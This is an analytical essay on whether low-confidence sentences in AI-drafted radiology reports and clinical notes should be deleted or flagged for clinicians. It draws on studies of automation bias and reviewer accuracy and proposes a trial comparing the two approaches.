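A radiologist with the X-ray on screen can check most flagged sentences quickly, so R is low and d could be high. The cutoff of 0.34 is a reasonable starting point here. Some checks take longer, such as comparing the X-ray with several earlier ones. If R is 2 instead of 0.5, the cutoff rises to 0.54.

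However, a radiologist who reads the whole image may also notice a finding that the filter deleted. This makes deletion less harmful than the basic formula assumes. If r is the chance that the radiologist restores a deleted finding, deletion costs p(1 − r)M, and the cutoff becomes:

p > (R + (1 − d)F) / ((1 − d)F + (1 − r − w)M)

If the radiologist restores half of the deleted findings, the cutoff rises from 0.34 to 0.57. So a careful reader improves the results of deletion as well as flagging. The case for flagging is strongest when the radiologist checks flagged sentences carefully but is unlikely to notice a missing finding, because nothing in the report shows that text was deleted.

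Better drafts need fewer flags. In MAIRA-X's drafts, 97.4% of sentences are free of errors, so an average sentence is well above the upper cutoff of 0.87. Only sentences with much lower scores would justify a check.

### A note signed in haste

In the pilot by Taylor and colleagues, doctors signed 14.9% of 960 AI-drafted notes without changing a word. They may still have read those notes, since 68% of the notes that doctors rated had no errors to correct. But editing ranged from an average of 1.9% of the words for one doctor to 69.3% for another, so doctors could respond very differently to the same flag.

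Flags only help if the doctor can tell true sentences from false ones. A hurried doctor might ignore every flag, which has the same result as leaving the sentences unmarked, apart from any time wasted. Another might strike out every flagged sentence without checking. Then d and w are both 1, and the total for flagging is R + pM, which is always more than the total for deletion.

Errors in a signed note can also spread. Lee, in *AI in Clinical Practice*, describes a hypothetical doctor who takes five seconds to sign a note with a missing symptom. The omission enters the legal record and every system that draws on it, and the next AI summary may treat an error in an old note as confirmed history. Errors could plausibly spread this way in practice.

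Copying doesn't necessarily make false statements the bigger worry, because omissions also spread, as in Lee's example. If d is 0.4 and copying doubles both F and M, the cutoff for flagging falls only from 0.57 to 0.55. If copying doubles F but not M, the cutoff rises to 0.72.

The type of sentence may matter more. At the same workshop, the rheumatologist Jinoos Yazdany described a patient who had serious side effects from the drug tacrolimus. They decided to stop it, but the AI scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus." A false instruction like this could do far more harm than a wrong detail in the patient's history, so a hospital could reasonably use a stricter threshold for the Plan section. It would also need to make sure the doctor's actual decision gets into the note, because deleting the false instruction would still leave the note without an instruction to stop the drug.

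### Text sent straight to a patient

When software sends text to a patient without review, no clinician can act on a flag. The patient could call the clinic about a doubtful sentence, but that makes R much higher, and many patients wouldn't know what to ask. The practical choice is to delete the sentence or keep it, and deletion is better when p is below F/(F + M), which is 0.625 with the earlier numbers.

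For drafts like ConRad's, this rule would delete more than 99% of the text. Even then, the expected harm would average about 2.5 units per sentence, or 15 for a six-sentence report. That equals the burden of 30 checks, so having a clinician write the report would probably be less burdensome. When so little of a draft is reliable, withholding it makes more sense than filtering it.

The filter is more likely to work well on more accurate text, but a single threshold still wouldn't suit every sentence. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* calls omission and invention particularly concerning errors in AI-written discharge instructions, but it doesn't estimate how often either occurs. The emergency summaries that Williams and colleagues studied show how much the harm can vary. In them, GPT-4 invented specialist follow-up 11 times and advice about when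 to return to the hospital 7 times.

An invented appointment could leave a patient waiting for a call that never comes. If F is 10 and M is 6 for a sentence about an appointment, the software should delete it when its chance of being correct is below 0.625. An invented warning to come back with chest pain would probably do little harm, but deleting a real one could be dangerous. If F is 2 and M is 10 for such a warning, the software should delete it only when its chance of being correct is below 0.17.

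## Whether clinicians catch flagged errors and still check the rest

In the cost examples, flagging was best for two of ConRad's three main groups of sentences if the clinician caught 80% of the false ones, and deletion was best for all three if she caught only 40%. Those percentages were assumed. The real ones depend on whether clinicians check flagged sentences and keep checking unflagged ones. Few experiments measure either habit directly, but more research covers how doctors respond to wrong advice from software.

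### How doctors respond to wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarizes an experiment on it by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with AI suggestions. The suggestions were scores on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, and they were deliberately wrong in 12 of the 40 cases. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers gave the correct rating only 19.8% of the time, down from 79.7%. Very experienced readers did so 45.5% of the time, down from 82.3%.

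Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of those cases wrong. The higher figures seem to come from cases with correct suggestions, which probably helped the readers. If so, the gap overstates how far they fell below their unaided accuracy.

In an earlier experiment that the same paper describes, people wrote all the advice, though some of it was labeled as coming from AI. Wrong advice still lowered accuracy, whether or not it had that label.

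Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, studied false alarms. Nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without software that marks possible aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall. Half of the scans had at least one false mark. These are the shares of ratings that called a falsely marked spot certainly normal:

| Readers | Without the software | With the software |
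|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63% | 23% |
| Moderately experienced | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced | 63% | 63% |

Only the change among inexperienced readers was statistically significant. Their recommendations for a follow-up MRI of these spots also rose, from 9 to 21. But the software also raised the share of real aneurysms they found from 69% to 100%. The study had only three readers at each level. Its set-up also encouraged trust in the software, because the readers first saw five examples in which the software was right and then had to look at its marks before the plain images.

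Many of the readers assumed the developers had tuned the software to miss very little, and they didn't worry much about aneurysms it hadn't marked. Two said that, for legal reasons, they would feel obliged to follow up a marked finding even if they doubted it. A confidence flag might put similar pressure on radiologists to order another scan or remove a sentence they believe is true.

The marks in these experiments indicate that something is present, whereas a confidence flag indicates that a sentence may be wrong. The experiments are therefore most relevant to false sentences that have no flag. They suggest that reviewers, especially junior doctors, will often miss such sentences, but don't show how well a warning would work.

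Signs of support, such as citations, can make wrong advice harder to reject. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians then saw an answer from CORA, a system that cites its sources, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

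In 48 cases, the physician started with the right answer and CORA had the wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that none of the citations supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 when they judged that at least one did. Those who already found CORA's answer plausible may have rated its sources more generously. Still, a high confidence rating or a green highlight also signals support and could make a false sentence more convincing in the same way.

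*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews MASAI, a Swedish trial of mammography screening with more than 105,000 women. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76). If readers had stopped looking wherever the software found nothing, these cancers would probably have become more common.

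Sánchez rates the evidence of harm as weaker because it comes from single studies or from designs with important limitations. But the results of MASAI and the mammography experiment can both be true, because MASAI measured the average effect of software that is usually right, while the experiment measured what happens when the software is wrong. A flagging system could similarly improve the average report and still leave most unflagged errors in place.

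Doctors can also ignore good advice, so a correct warning may not change what they write. In a randomized trial that Sánchez describes, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and those without it scored 74%, although the model alone scored 92%.

### What reviewers catch in drafted notes and messages

Bala (2026), in *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, warns that doctors are tempted to stop checking, and cites a UC Davis Health pilot by Taylor and colleagues in which doctors signed nearly 15% of AI-drafted notes without edits. The vendor could supply this measure for only 13% of the pilot's 7,545 notes, and the published results don't show how many of the unedited notes contained an error, so the figure is weak evidence of careless review. Taylor and colleagues suggest a better use for the measure, tracking the share of unedited notes over time as a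 possible sign of falling vigilance.

A known error gives a more direct test. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI drafts that found one fabricated statement, about a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed it, and the least experienced one left it in. That is 83%, but with only six physicians the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to nearly 100%, which includes both the 80% and the 40% in the cost examples.

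Review can remove many errors when there are many to find. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

Most of the evidence on replies to patients is about the AI drafts rather than the messages sent. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems* reports that 7% of AI-drafted replies would have been unsafe if left unedited. How many unsafe replies reached patients depends on how many the physicians caught. If they caught 80%, 1.4% of all replies would still go out unsafe, and if they caught 40%, 4.2% would.

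Some replies are bad because they omit something, which a flag can't mark. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a study of 146,000 patient-doctor conversations. In one, a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug asked about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the medication might require some changes to her diet. Her physician instead asked whether she could be pregnant. The draft's main fault was the missing question, and a low confidence score on the existing sentence wouldn't have revealed it.

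### Experiments that mark text for the reader

Bedi and colleagues ran the closest test in medicine, a preliminary study of 75 clinician reviews with and without CARE's flags. CARE flags unsupported sentences in the summary and puts blue flags on source sentences that the summary may have left out. Their main result is that clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions without flags and 60.3% with them, and the reviews took no longer with flags.

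Bedi and colleagues also give a higher figure of 79.0% for "assisted" coverage, which seems to include omissions that the software pointed out but the clinician didn't identify. The flags helped, but if that reading is right, clinicians passed over flags on nearly a fifth of all omissions. An X-ray system couldn't copy the blue flags directly, because the missing finding is in an image, not a source sentence.

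Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) tested highlighted drafts of chest CT reports in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*. For each of 20 scans, three readers edited either a standard template for a normal scan or a draft by GPT-4. Half of the drafts had one to three deliberate errors. The software highlighted every abnormal finding, right or wrong.

The drafts cut median reporting time from 573 to 435 seconds. Signed reports averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors with a draft and 0.38 with a template, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring about drafts but provides little evidence about confidence flags, because the highlights marked abnormal findings, not doubtful ones, and no group edited the same drafts without highlights.

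*RadCLARE* describes software that checks finished radiology reports, marks suspected errors in color and suggests corrections. The monthly error rate in final reports fell significantly after the software was introduced in June 2023, though other changes over the same period could have contributed. The software also checks for semantic errors, such as a word that sounds like the intended one. A radiologist can often confirm those by reading the sentence, whereas checking a doubtful finding means going back to the image.

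Studies of general text suggest that marks work better when they link to evidence. *Traceable Text* (2024) tested summaries in which each phrase linked to its source. When the summary contained invented information, people answered questions correctly 70% of the time with the links and 12.5% without them. They were also faster with the links, averaging 1.8 minutes instead of 2.9. But they were no more confident, which suggests that people who were misled didn't realize it.

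For an X-ray draft, the equivalent would be a flag that opens the relevant part of the image, though it would have to open the right part. *HoT* (2025), which highlights the facts behind a model's answer, found that highlights helped people check answers faster, but it also cites earlier work in which poor highlights made people less accurate.

### How much checking ConRad's flags would require

The sentence counts that Bani-Harouni and colleagues used to test deletion also show what a reviewer would face if the software flagged those sentences instead. For every 100 sentences in ConRad's drafts, about 58 counted as wrong:

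| Per 100 sentences | Flag ratings below 6 | Flag ratings below 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 27 | 67 |
| Flagged and wrong | 19 (72% of flagged) | 43 (65% of flagged) |
| Unmarked | 73 | 33 |
| Unmarked and wrong | 39 (53% of unmarked) | 15 (44% of unmarked) |
| Share of all errors flagged | 33% | 75% |

At a threshold of 6, the flags are worth checking, since nearly three in four are on wrong sentences, but they cover only a third of the errors. A reviewer who read only the flagged sentences, judged every one correctly and removed the wrong ones would remove 19 errors and leave 39, so 48% of the remaining sentences would still be wrong. If she caught only 80% of the flagged errors, she would remove about a quarter of all the errors in the draft.

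At a threshold of 8, the same perfect reviewer has to check two thirds of the draft and still leaves 15 errors, with 26% of the remaining text wrong. Reading the other third would increase her work by half and give her a chance to catch those errors, so the flags save little reading at this threshold.

Editing also takes time. Tim Burdick, a physician who worked on the Dartmouth study, guesses that AI-drafted messages help substantially only when physicians edit less than 30% of the content. If the same is true of X-ray reports, ConRad's drafts would save little time even with perfect flags.

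These error rates are overestimates, because they count true findings as errors when the reference report leaves them out. It's hard to know how often this happens. But even if half of the unmarked sentences counted as errors at a threshold of 6 were correct, about 27% of the unmarked sentences would still be wrong, so a reviewer couldn't skip them.

As drafts become more accurate, the main danger shifts from errors in the unmarked text to reviewers ignoring the flags. In the earlier example with 97.4% of sentences correct, only about 5 of the 784 unmarked sentences (0.7%) would be wrong, so skipping them would do much less damage than in a weak draft. But nine in ten flags would be false alarms, and a reviewer who learns this may stop checking them.

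### What readers may infer from unmarked text

In *SPANUQ*, Zhang and colleagues warn that a reader who sees some phrases highlighted may reasonably infer that "the unhighlighted remainder has been checked, which it has not". They consider this inference most dangerous for confident errors.

In their own data, human annotators judged 2,000 phrases from general-knowledge answers, each with an uncertainty label based on how often repeated samples contradicted it. Only 5.8% of the phrases with labels below 0.2 were wrong, but there were so many of them that they contained about a quarter of all the errors. If these phrases were left unmarked, a reader could reasonably trust each one and still miss those errors.

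Zhang and colleagues warn about this inference but don't test whether readers make it. Radiologists' comments in the aneurysm study suggest that some would.

Zhang and colleagues want the interface to make clear that low uncertainty doesn't guarantee correctness, and to avoid visual conventions that imply the text has been verified. Careful wording can also help with flagged sentences. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, although the effect depended on the phrasing. In a radiology report, "AI confidence low: check the image" would be safer than "possible", which sounds like clinical doubt.

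The same paper describes cognitive forcing, or designing the interface so that people have to think before they accept a suggestion. For example, a radiologist might have to record her main findings before the draft appears. Such designs have reduced overreliance, but they have often been harder to use and less satisfying for users. They also aren't a complete solution. The physicians in the CORA study all gave their own answer first, and many still dropped a correct one when the citations looked convincing.

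Another response is to limit the number of flags so that each one gets proper attention. With ConRad, a limit of one flag per six-sentence draft would mark at most 17% of the text. If those flags were as accurate as flags on scores below 6, they would cover only about a fifth of the errors. For medical and legal review, Zhang and colleagues instead suggest a lower uncertainty threshold and more flags. A limit makes sense only if the unmarked text is already good or if someone will read all of it anyway.

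A hospital can use spot checks to estimate how often unmarked sentences are wrong. The software would pick unmarked sentences at random and prompt the radiologist to check them against the image, without showing whether the confidence score was high or low. If 53% of the unmarked sentences in ConRad's drafts are wrong, five checks would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one error. If the error rate were 0.7%, finding one error would take around 150 checks on average. If 300 checks found no errors, the hospital could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%.

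Spot checks might also keep radiologists in the habit of reading unmarked sentences, though that would need testing. Spot checks, like flags, can't reveal findings the report leaves out.

### A trial to compare deletion, flagging and unmarked drafts

The most useful trial would give radiologists real AI drafts in three versions: one with every sentence below a confidence threshold deleted, one with those sentences flagged, and one with them left in unflagged. Acosta and colleagues' standard template would be a sensible fourth version, to show whether any of the drafts is better than no draft. Software would assign the versions at random, and no radiologist would see the same patient twice, since she might remember the case.

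A separate panel of experts would establish the correct findings from the images, because using the original reports would repeat the problem with GREEN, where a true finding can count as an error. The panel would then count the false statements and missing findings in each signed report and rate how serious they were, without knowing which version the radiologist had worked from. The trial would also record the time taken.

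Such a trial would replace the guesses in the cost formula with measurements:

- how often radiologists remove a flagged sentence that is false
- how often they remove a flagged sentence that is true
- how often they restore a true finding that the filter deleted
- how many minutes each flag adds

The most interesting comparison may be of how often radiologists catch false sentences that score above the threshold. These sentences look the same in the flagged and unflagged drafts. If radiologists catch fewer of them when other sentences are flagged, the flags have made them less careful with the rest of the text. A trial that counted only flagged errors would miss this effect and could make flagging look better than it is.

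The size of the trial would depend largely on how accurate the drafts are. Suppose radiologists normally catch half of these high-scoring errors, and the trial needs an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 40%. A standard calculation gives about 385 such errors for each version. About 165 six-sentence reports drafted by ConRad would contain that many, if its reported error rate is accurate. At the 97.4% accuracy in the earlier example, it would take more than 12,000 reports. Errors in the same report or by the same reader aren't independent, so the real numbers would be higher. If the drafts are accurate, researchers would probably have to plant errors, as Acosta and colleagues did, and these may be easier or harder to notice than a model's own errors.

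No published trial seems to have compared summaries with flags, without flags, and with the flagged sentences deleted. The study by Bedi and colleagues comes closest, because clinicians reviewed summaries with and without flags, but it doesn't appear to have tested deletion.
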